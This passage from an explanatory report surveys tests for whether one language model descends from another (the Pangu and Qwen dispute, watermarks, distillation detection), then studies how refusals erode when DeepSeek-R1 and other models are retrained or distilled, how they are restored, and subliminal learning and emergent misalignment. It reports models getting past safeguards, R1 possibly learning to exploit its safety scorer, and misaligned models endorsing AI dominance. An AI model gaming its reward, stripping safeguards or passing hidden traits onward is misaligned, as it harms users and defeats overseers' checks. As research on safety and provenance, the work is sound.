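*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that critics on Chinese developer forums considered standard deviations too crude to establish copying. They had a point, because the method reduces a matrix with millions of weights to one number, and two developers who use similar designs and training recipes might get similar sequences. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, and it's unclear how much of that came from shared weights rather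 than shared methods. Twelve models are also a small sample for deciding what counts as unusual. Sequences from models with different numbers of layers had to be stretched to a common length first, which could have lowered their scores and made Pangu's look more exceptional.

HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei answered that it followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used Qwen's code, but a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights.

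### A stronger test of the same pair

A month later, *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), by a Tsinghua University researcher, compared the two models' weights. Pangu and Qwen have different tokenizers, so comparing tokenizers, which helped expose Composer 2, would have missed any connection. But their vocabularies share 101,486 tokens. Every language model's weights include a table with a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and Zhang compared the two models' rows for the shared tokens.

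If one table came from the other, their columns should still correspond, even if someone has shuffled them to hide the copying. Zhang calculated the rotation that best aligned the two tables, found the reordering of columns closest to that rotation, and scored how well they agreed. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862 out of a maximum of 5,120, which is the number of columns.

Zhang then estimated a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the models were unrelated:

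p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2),

where c is the score and n the number of columns. The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for having picked the best one. With 5,120 columns, the formula can't rule out chance for scores below about 280. For 3,862, it gives a p-value of about 10 to the power of minus 3.2 million.

That number is not reliable as an exact figure. Zhang warns that rounding errors could, in a bad case, halve the score to 1,931, which would still be about seven times what chance could plausibly produce.

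Zhang also checked for false matches. He trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models matched when they shared a starting point, but not when they shared only a dataset. The method found no link between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It did link Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, despite trillions of tokens of further training between them. The tests included too few unrelated pairs to give a reliable false-match rate.

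Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, and the evidence is strong. The test gives the same result whichever model came first, so release dates are needed to tell which one descends from the other. Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. The two models could instead share an unpublished ancestor, but that would also contradict Huawei's account.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) developed another p-value test, which uses traces of a model's random starting weights. They showed that even an untrained model strongly favours certain outputs when given random input, and that a faint version of this preference survives training. Their test finds the outputs that both models favour and checks whether the responses rise and fall together. In small models, comparisons between a trained model and its own starting point gave p-values below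 0.001, while mismatched pairs with the same training data gave values from 0.035 to 0.43. Their threshold of 0.01 therefore gave no false matches, but a threshold of 0.05 would have given one. They also advise against treating a p-value of 10⁻²⁶⁰ as stronger evidence than 10⁻²⁰, since both are far below the level of numerical noise.

### How often tests with full access go wrong

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tests that require access to both models' weights. It used 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. One test, PCS, covered slightly fewer pairs because it can't handle some compressed models. Any pair scoring at least 0.5 counted as related.

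| Test | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling does not change | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same prompts | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal activity along chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
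| TrFP | How much each layer changes the activity | 100% | 100% |

REEF classified every unrelated pair as related. Part of the problem is its similarity measure, which scored two sets of random noise at 0.976 in a setting typical of these tests. A corrected version scored them at 0.001. But even with the correction, unrelated trained models averaged 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same designs with random weights. Training on similar text apparently makes models' internal activity similar, so this similarity is poor evidence of copying. A stricter threshold would help REEF only partly, because one Qwen3 model scored higher against an unrelated model than against its own instruction-tuned version.

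The team that invented TrFP also reported its perfect result. TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, which would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 0.4% if the pairs were independent. The same models appear in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the rate could be higher.

Direct comparisons of weights usually survive fine-tuning, but heavy retraining weakens some of them. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, does more damage. It reduced PCS's scores almost to zero and left ICS below 0.58, while TrFP stayed stable. TrFP also recognised all the merged models in the collection. *SELF* (2025), another weight test, measures the distance between two models' fingerprints. All the related models it tested were less than 21 apart, and all the unrelated ones were more than 34 apart. A version of Qwen retrained for programming was at the edge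 of the related group, at 20.98, so a model retrained even more heavily might fall between the two groups.

### Comparing answers

If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can usually compare only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that uses these answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative should often give the same output as its parent. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. The test therefore checks whether the suspect model agrees with its alleged parent significantly more than with any of a set of control models known not to be its parent.

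Here is an example with invented numbers. An auditor gives 1,000 prompts to a suspect, its alleged parent and ten controls, and records the first token of each answer. The suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 620 prompts and with the closest control on 540. If the true rates of agreement were equal, the best estimate of both would be the average, 0.58. The difference, measured in standard errors, is

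z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6.

The probability of a difference at least this large in the parent's favour occurring by chance (the p-value) is about 0.00015. The formula simplifies by treating the two counts as independent, although both use the same prompts. If the auditor had tried 50 possible parents before finding this one, a standard correction would multiply the p-value by 50, giving about 0.007, which is still fairly convincing.

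If the auditor adds an eleventh control, trained on nearly the same data as the alleged parent, and the suspect agrees with it on 600 prompts, z falls to 0.9 and the p-value rises to 0.18. The test then no longer gives evidence of descent, although neither the suspect nor the alleged parent has changed. A low p-value rules out only the explanations that the controls represent.

Shared training data is a realistic alternative explanation. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared 32 models using fingerprints made from sets of tokens, and models that shared training data but no weights had the highest average similarity of any category.

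Answers are also a poor way to tell closely related models apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), classifiers could easily distinguish some members of a family, but in one comparison their accuracy was only 54% to 62%, against 50% for guessing. An auditor might therefore identify the right family but not the right parent. Heavy fine-tuning should make a test based on answers even weaker, and so should merging two models, because the merged model's answers would draw on both parents.

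### Fingerprints and watermarks planted in advance

A developer can prepare for these disputes by planting a fingerprint in its model before release. Zhang describes the usual method, which is to add random pairs of keys and values to the training data. The developer later gives a key to a suspect model and checks whether it produces the matching value. If the value is six random hexadecimal digits, a model that never saw the pair has about a one in 17 million chance of guessing it. The developer needs only ordinary access to the suspect model, but it must have kept the pair secret.

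A similar check exposed the model Llama3-V as a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. That check used rare ancient inscriptions as keys and the corresponding modern characters as values.

Yoon and colleagues argue that long retraining can erase planted fingerprints. Distillation is a more basic problem for secret pairs. A company that copies a model by collecting its answers will almost certainly never include the secret key in its questions, so the model it trains on those answers won't learn the paired value. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) assumes this in its distillation experiment, where the copier can send only ordinary questions.

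A watermark in the text avoids this difficulty because it is present in ordinary answers. At each position, a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the teacher produces green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text also produces green tokens more often.

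*TextSeal* (2026) trained small Qwen students on a teacher's watermarked reasoning to test whether the watermark would pass to them. All three watermarks it tried did, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ in the strongest case. Watermarking did not significantly change how much the students improved at mathematics, so a copier would have had little reason to suspect it. This test requires open access to the student.

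The detector in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) needs only the student's text. A Llama student model learned the teacher's watermark from 40,000 passages. But students of an unwatermarked teacher also triggered the detector slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time, so an auditor who relied on that 1% figure would accuse somewhat more innocent developers than expected. Further training may also remove a watermark, and a copier can have another model paraphrase the teacher's text before training on it.

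### Why distillation is harder to show

Two models that start from different random weights have practically no chance of ending up with the same arrangement of billions of numbers. Copied weights are therefore good evidence of descent, and that evidence can survive trillions of tokens of further training. A distilled student, by contrast, receives only text, and two models can write similar text for many innocent reasons. Both may have been trained on the same websites, or both may be giving the correct answer. The teacher's answers may also have spread across the internet before the student's developer collected its data.

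DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1 model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.98 between this model's weights and those of a Qwen relative, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. The test correctly identified the source of the weights, but the score does not show that the model was trained on R1's outputs.

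Without a watermark, tests for distillation need additional information. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of it to see what changed, and describes the problem as quite difficult without that version. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained comparison students, some on the teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers. They measured how well the suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning and used the comparison students to turn that score into a p-value. The test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, but the study was preliminary and covered only one teacher and one type of student. A real auditor often wouldn't know which base model or questions the suspect's developer had used, and so couldn't train such close comparisons.

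False accusations are a particular risk when a test has to choose from a list of possible teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that one earlier method has no built-in way to reject every candidate, so it always assigns a student's response to one of them. Even a correct match can be ambiguous, because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other. A developer that sells access to its model can also use its own records of who sent which questions as evidence. The American accusations of September 2026 drew on evidence of that kind.

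### Descent and responsibility

Proof of descent shows where a model's weights or training text came from, but not who caused a particular behaviour. If Pangu gave dangerous instructions, Zhang's result would make Qwen a possible source, but Yoon and colleagues report that Huawei claimed to have trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. As with Composer 2, only testing could show what that training changed.

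An investigator would have to run the same test on both models. In the homework-app example, if Aldine's original refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and Brack's fine-tuned version refuses 60, Brack's changes probably caused most of the difference. If both refuse 60, the weakness was probably there already, although Brack could still have found it by testing. If several companies modified the model in turn, an investigator would need a copy from each stage, and companies often don't publish those.

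Distillation makes this harder. Testing the student's base model would show whether the behaviour was there before distillation. To separate the effect of the teacher's answers from the effect of the choice of questions, an investigator would have to train a second student from the same base, on the same questions but with answers from a different teacher.

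## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors: whether refusals survive retraining and distillation

Researchers have tested how refusals change from one model to the next in the R1 family. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. By April 2025, the American search company Perplexity had released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1 itself, and Microsoft had released another, MAI-DS-R1.

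The tests of this family date from 2025, but newer DeepSeek models have similar weaknesses. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

A derivative model can fail to refuse harmful requests because nobody trained it to, or because later training weakened the refusals it had. The difference matters for deciding which company should have acted, but much of the published evidence on R1 doesn't show which happened. Whoever modifies a model can also restore refusals, sometimes at very little cost.

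### What R1's weights carry with them

R1 started from the same pre-trained base as DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems, where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes how DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to train a second model that scored R1's answers for safety. DeepSeek applied such scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. It found that R1 might learn to exploit the scoring if it continued for more steps.

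DeepSeek also runs a safeguard on its own chat service. A program checks each question against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, V3 reviews the conversation against a set of safety rules, and the service can retract the answer. DeepSeek tested both models with and without this system, using HarmBench (a public set of harmful requests) and 1,120 questions of its own.

| Test | V3 alone | V3 with hosted safeguard | R1 alone | R1 with hosted safeguard |
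|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe responses | 67.0% | 96.0% | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek's questions: unsafe responses | 17.6% | 5.3% | 25.2% | 8.5% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without DeepSeek's filter, so 35.0% is the relevant HarmBench score for developers who modify it. DeepSeek recommends, but does not require, that companies serving R1 build a similar filter.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright, since the model readily supplied song lyrics. Copyright can't explain the whole gap between R1 and V3, because on DeepSeek's own questions about illegal activity, R1 gave unsafe responses 28.9% of the time and V3 17.3%. R1's HarmBench score rises from 35.0% to 58.0% when the grader sees only the final answer, so a good deal of the harmful material was in the reasoning, and a company can make its product safer by hiding that reasoning without changing the weights.

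Other tests of R1 gave quite different results. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, about eight points more than V3. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got harmful answers from R1 to all 50 of the HarmBench prompts the team tried. No single score describes how safe R1 is, but a test can still show how two versions of a model differ.

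### The distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason like R1, using about 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) breaks the examples down into roughly 600,000 reasoning problems and 200,000 other tasks, such as writing. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that fine-tuning worked better than its attempts to train small models directly with reinforcement learning.

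Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek documented no safety training for these students. DeepSeek also appears to have trained R1 itself on the same 800,000 examples, before the stage that included the safety scores. If so, the students learned from a version of R1 that hadn't finished its own safety training, which may have made this worse. Their training data may still have included some refusals, because DeepSeek took part of the non-reasoning data from V3's training set.

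Zhang and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom compared all six students with the corresponding Qwen and Llama chat models on risky questions in Chinese.

| Model family and size | Refused: chat model | Refused: R1 student | Harmful: chat model | Harmful: R1 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Math, 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen Math, 7 billion | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
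| Llama, 8 billion | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The refusal rates differed by less than five points in every row. Four students gave fewer harmful answers than their chat models, and the other two gave slightly more. The differences were larger on a multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, where four students did worse overall and all six did worse at recognising discrimination. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 81.9% on the test, compared with 91.6% for its chat model.

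Zhang and colleagues present these results as the effect of distillation, but they may have compared the students with the wrong starting models. They used chat models, which had already learned to refuse during post-training by Alibaba or Meta. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that two of the students were built from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the names of the versions without that post-training. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, these students had few refusals to lose. They would have learned nearly all of them from DeepSeek's examples and ended up refusing almost as often as the chat models. That would make the table a fairly encouraging result for distillation.

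Another experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues also suggests that the students learned how to refuse from R1. They took opening sentences from the Llama student's reasoning about harmful requests and had the model continue from each one 15 times. One opening could lead to refusal almost every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance almost every time. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student, which had a different base model but the same teacher, so both students apparently picked up even arbitrary habits from R1.

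Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had distilled from one of its own larger models. It tended to refuse more than the R1 students, so distillation doesn't have to produce a permissive model. It probably helped that Alibaba controlled both the teacher and the student.

### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Perplexity and Microsoft both wanted R1 to answer questions that it avoided for political reasons. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which R1, asked for the pros and cons of population control, praised the Chinese government's population policy and listed no cons. On 3,300 prompts about such topics in 11 languages, Microsoft's version gave a proper response 99.3% of the time and Perplexity's 99.1%. Microsoft's rate was 2.2 times R1's, which puts R1 at about 45%.

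R1's political evasions and its refusals of dangerous requests are both learned behaviors stored in its weights, so training against one could easily weaken the other. Microsoft tried to prevent this by adding 110,000 safety examples, based on the public Tulu 3 dataset, to the roughly 350,000 examples on blocked topics that it used to retrain R1. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page on its Azure cloud service, R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets.

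The resulting model, MAI-DS-R1, answered more political questions and fewer harmful ones. Hassan and colleagues found that it produced harmful content less than half as often as R1 or R1 1776 on 320 HarmBench requests. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and some of the improvement was on copyright requests. For example, MAI-DS-R1 declined to provide the lyrics of "Piano Man", while the other two models supplied them. MAI-DS-R1 also sometimes gave harmful information after refusing. When the testers asked how to steal cars, it declined, then described the weak points of several car models.

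A company building on Microsoft's model could have had trouble learning any of this. The model card on Hugging Face, Microsoft's *MAI DS R1*, says in its summary that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples", but Microsoft's announcement reports that it answered them. The card does warn that the model can still produce unsafe content, and it advises developers to add filters and monitoring.

The safer version also had few users. The card shows 284 downloads in the previous month. In January 2026, the *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, showed that no provider had served the model since 12 December 2025. Microsoft's repair doesn't help people who kept using R1 or built on it directly.

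### Harmless training that erodes refusals

The R1 comparisons involve simultaneous changes in data, training method and purpose. A controlled experiment from September 2026 isolates the effect of distilling models on harmless tasks. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each one with a larger model of the same family as its teacher, on a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the training signal came from the dataset's reference answers and half from matching the teacher's output probabilities.

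The researchers also trained two versions of each student, one with a chat template and one without. A chat template adds special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers then tested every version with the template, which chat services normally use. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests on two benchmarks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
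|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

On the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, no student got worse by more than about eight points. The models had refusals to begin with and the training data contained nothing harmful, so the training eroded those refusals. This erosion didn't require a teacher, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the markers also raised Qwen's HarmBench rate, to 31.9%.

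Budathoki and colleagues suggest that modifiers who care about safety train without the markers. However, students trained this way improved less at following instructions, and the method may also hide some of the damage. When tested on text without markers, the Gemma student trained without them complied with 34.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 27.6% for the one trained with them. A modifier who ran only the standard tests would have missed this result.

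They also conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but students whose format didn't match their teacher's may simply have learned less. Llama's HarmBench rate stayed between 11% and 14%, close to where it started, when only the teacher or only the student used the markers. It rose to 29.8% when neither used them and 39.8% when both did.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained small adapters instead of all the weights, and the largest student had 3 billion parameters. They used only general instructions, so the figures may not hold for code or mathematics, the main subjects of Composer 2 and the R1 students. Automated judges graded all the answers, but the judges differed between benchmarks, so comparisons between benchmarks are unreliable. Comparisons within one benchmark are much less affected.

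### The medical student and its weak teacher

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (December 2025), Jahan and Sun tested distillation from text alone. They put medical questions to Meditron-7B and used 25,000 of its ordinary answers to train an adapter for Llama-3 8B. They then gave both models 50 harmful medical prompts. Llama gave unsafe answers to 43 with the adapter and 23 without it, and Meditron gave unsafe answers to 33.

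The teacher was a poor source of safety behaviour, since two-thirds of its answers were unsafe. The grading is also hard to interpret, because by one measure Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 prompts, yet the automated judge marked 33 of its answers as unsafe.

Fifty prompts are too few to estimate the rates precisely. For example, 43 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The evidence that the student is less safe than the teacher is stronger than that range suggests. Their verdicts differed on 10 prompts, and the student had exactly 10 more unsafe answers, so the student's answer must have been the unsafe one each time. If the two models were equally likely to give the unsafe answer on those prompts, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

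In a larger run, Jahan and Sun used another model to generate 5,000 harmful prompts and found a smaller gap. The unsafe rates were 65.3% for the student, 48.9% for the teacher and 47.7% for the untuned Llama. Many of the prompts are rewordings of one another, so they provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent tests would.

The student may also have learned little from this particular teacher. On one measure of similarity, its answers to harmless questions were less like Meditron's (0.42) than the untuned Llama's answers were (0.50). The experiment may therefore be better evidence about fine-tuning on medical answers in general than about copying Meditron. The untuned Llama also had few refusals to lose, since it gave substantive answers to 39 of the 50 prompts.

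### Why answers without refusals cause this

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to increase

Σ log p(answer | question),

where the sum runs over all the examples in the training data. If every answer is a helpful one, no term in the sum gets smaller when the model stops refusing dangerous requests. The training has no reason to protect refusals, and they survive only where it happens to leave the relevant weights alone. Harmless task data contains few refusals or none, and Jahan and Sun's student never saw one labelled as such, or any other sign of where its teacher drew the line.

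Refusals may be especially easy to disturb. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a chat model's answer. Training on thousands of examples that open with a direct answer changes those same words. Budathoki and colleagues similarly explain the effect of the markers by saying that a chat model learns to refuse at the point where the user's turn ends and its own begins, and that harmless examples in the same format overwrite what it learned there.

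Their measurements partly support this. Inside each model they found a direction, a particular combination of internal values, that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They compared this direction before and after distillation on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. Similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 with the markers but stayed at 0.97 or above without them. However, Llama's compliance on HarmBench more than doubled without the markers, even though the direction had barely changed, so something else must also affect compliance.

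If the explanation is right, more training on harmless data should weaken refusals further, and the limited evidence is consistent with this. Jahan and Sun's student gave unsafe answers to 38 of the 50 prompts after 5,000 training examples and 43 after 10,000. A version trained on 1,000 examples from another medical dataset gave 34 unsafe answers, 11 more than the untuned Llama. In the template study, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose steadily from 19.2% to 51.4% as the researchers increased the share of examples with markers.

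A student model could also pick up harmful behaviour from its teacher, even from data that look harmless. An April 2026 experiment suggests that direct copying is often a small part of the problem. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to judge when a question calls for treating groups of people differently. For instance, a religious body may prefer a member of its own faith as head of religious education, but an employer may not choose a software engineer by ethnicity. The Llama student trained on short explanations of the right answers written by a DeepSeek model.

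The student's accuracy rose from 39% to about 68%, so a test that checked only the yes-or-no answers would have shown an improvement. But its explanations became more harmful in 435 of 1,624 test cases, or 26.8%. Only 2.0% of the teacher's own explanations had the same kinds of fault. In one case, the student correctly answered that a Catholic diocese could prefer a Catholic, then justified this by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

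Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 cases, trained the student on them as well, and found that 119 cases remained. That figure overstates the repair's success, because the student had by then trained on the questions used to count the failures. They also tested the repaired model on four outside sets of safety prompts. Its language was clearly less toxic on two sets, but its hate-speech scores were higher on two.

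DART measures harmful explanations, not refusals, but it also shows why a falling refusal rate can be good or bad. On 280 realistic questions about subjects such as medicine and law, refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0% and the answers improved, so many of the original refusals were unnecessary. On the 5,920 outside safety prompts, the share the model declined to answer fell from 22.8% to zero. Pan and colleagues count this as a gain too, but if the public will use the model, never declining is at least a reason to test it further.

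### Restoring refusals

Since the training data caused the problem, a modifier can often fix it by changing the data. Microsoft did this by adding safety examples to MAI-DS-R1. Zhang and colleagues did it for R1 and all six of its students, using about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems. They included the reasoning problems because training on safety alone might have made the models worse at reasoning.

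Accuracy on the multiple-choice safety test rose by an average of 10.7 points, with no notable loss in mathematics, science or programming. Refusals rose by 8.4 points according to the paper's results table, and the figure of 18.4 in its introduction looks like a misprint. The training data covered some of the same subjects as the test, such as discrimination, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of harm.

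Distillation can also be used to repair a model's refusals. In *SafeSteer* (June 2026), Li, An and colleagues used a copy of the student as the teacher. They found the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and added it at every step, which made the teacher refuse everything, including harmless requests. Training the student to match this teacher on every token would have ruined it, so they trained it to match only on the 50 tokens whose probability the change raised most consistently, which they call safety tokens.

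The student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and at each position the training reduced

Σ p_S(v) · log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

which is the earlier distillation formula with student and teacher swapped. The sum covers only the 50 safety tokens, so the training puts no direct pressure on the rest of the vocabulary.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | General ability before | After |
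|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The compliance figures are averages over seven safety benchmarks, and the ability scores over five general tests. Qwen improved a great deal and Llama only a little. Li and colleagues started with models that were already fairly safe, so they strengthened existing refusals rather than rebuilding lost ones. It is unclear whether 100 prompts would be enough for a student model like Jahan and Sun's.

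A company that can retrain a model can afford even 50,000 examples, and public safety datasets exist. In the homework-app example, Brack could have mixed refusals into its tutoring conversations, then tested the retrained model and Aldine's original on the same harmful requests. It would also have needed to check that the model still answered ordinary chemistry questions. Aldine could not have done this for Brack because it never saw the tutoring data or the finished model. Corvo could have tested the model before serving it, and could also have repaired it if it had the weights and some training capacity.

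Restored refusals are no more permanent than the originals, because the next company's harmless training can erode them again. Protecting refusals from a modifier who wants to remove them is a harder problem, which OpenAI tried to measure before releasing its gpt-oss models.

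## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences, and even its misconduct, from data that never mentions them. They called this subliminal learning. It may therefore not be enough for a modifier to read a teacher's answers and delete any that look harmful before training on them.

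### The number experiments

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers give a model, called the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then take a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, called the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings, it often names the owl.

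The change can be large. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights they trained in full.

Cloud and colleagues also tested computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and some of their teacher models misbehaved instead of favoring an animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but appeared in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

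Training on numbers alone might change a model's preferences, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that long training on numbers damaged the control students' general language ability about as much as the other students', but the control students gained no preference for the animal.

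In another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each reply, which destroyed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). That suggests the order of the numbers matters. But in some small models, Tang, Anand and Paulo kept only the frequency of each number, drew the lists at random, and still got 40% to 92% of the original transfer, even though a filter that looked for suspicious sequences would have found nothing in those lists.

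### Emergent misalignment

The misbehaving teachers came from an earlier discovery by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) lists endorsements of AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny as examples. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misconduct caused by narrow training on bad examples. Training on bad medical or financial advice has the same effect as training on insecure code.

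The cause of this is not settled. It may be easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad in only one area. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples of one task in one subject, such as medical tutoring, and tested whether the misconduct spread to other tasks and subjects. It spread easily from medicine to finance or sport, but less easily from tutoring to summarising or critique. A company that checked its model only on the kind of task it had trained it on could therefore overestimate or underestimate the misconduct on other tasks. Repair was much easier, since training on good examples of almost any task brought the misconduct close to zero.

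This means a company could build on a harmful teacher model even if its developer had no malicious intent. A poorly reviewed set of training examples could be enough, and the next company might use the resulting model to generate data on an unrelated subject.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose the teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step, Δθ_T, on any subject. The student then takes one small step, Δθ_S, towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The theorem states that

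Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0.

The dot means multiplying the two steps weight by weight and adding the results. A positive total means the student moved partly in the teacher's direction, and a negative total would mean it moved away. The theorem rules out a negative total, whatever the training data are about.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the argument. When the teacher's weights change by a small step Δθ_T, its outputs change by JΔθ_T, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student trained to match the new outputs moves in proportion to JᵀJΔθ_T. The dot product of this step with Δθ_T is proportional to |JΔθ_T|², which can't be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's. If the teacher's step made it like owls more, a student's step partly in the same direction should have the same effect on the student. If the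 teacher's step left the visible outputs unchanged, the square is zero and the student learns nothing.

An invented model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its score for continuing a list with the number 7 is 2a + b, and its score for naming the owl is a + 3b. Training the teacher to name the owl changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the owl score, for example to a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The teacher's owl score rises from 0 to 1.0, and its score for 7 rises from 0 to 0.5 as a side effect.

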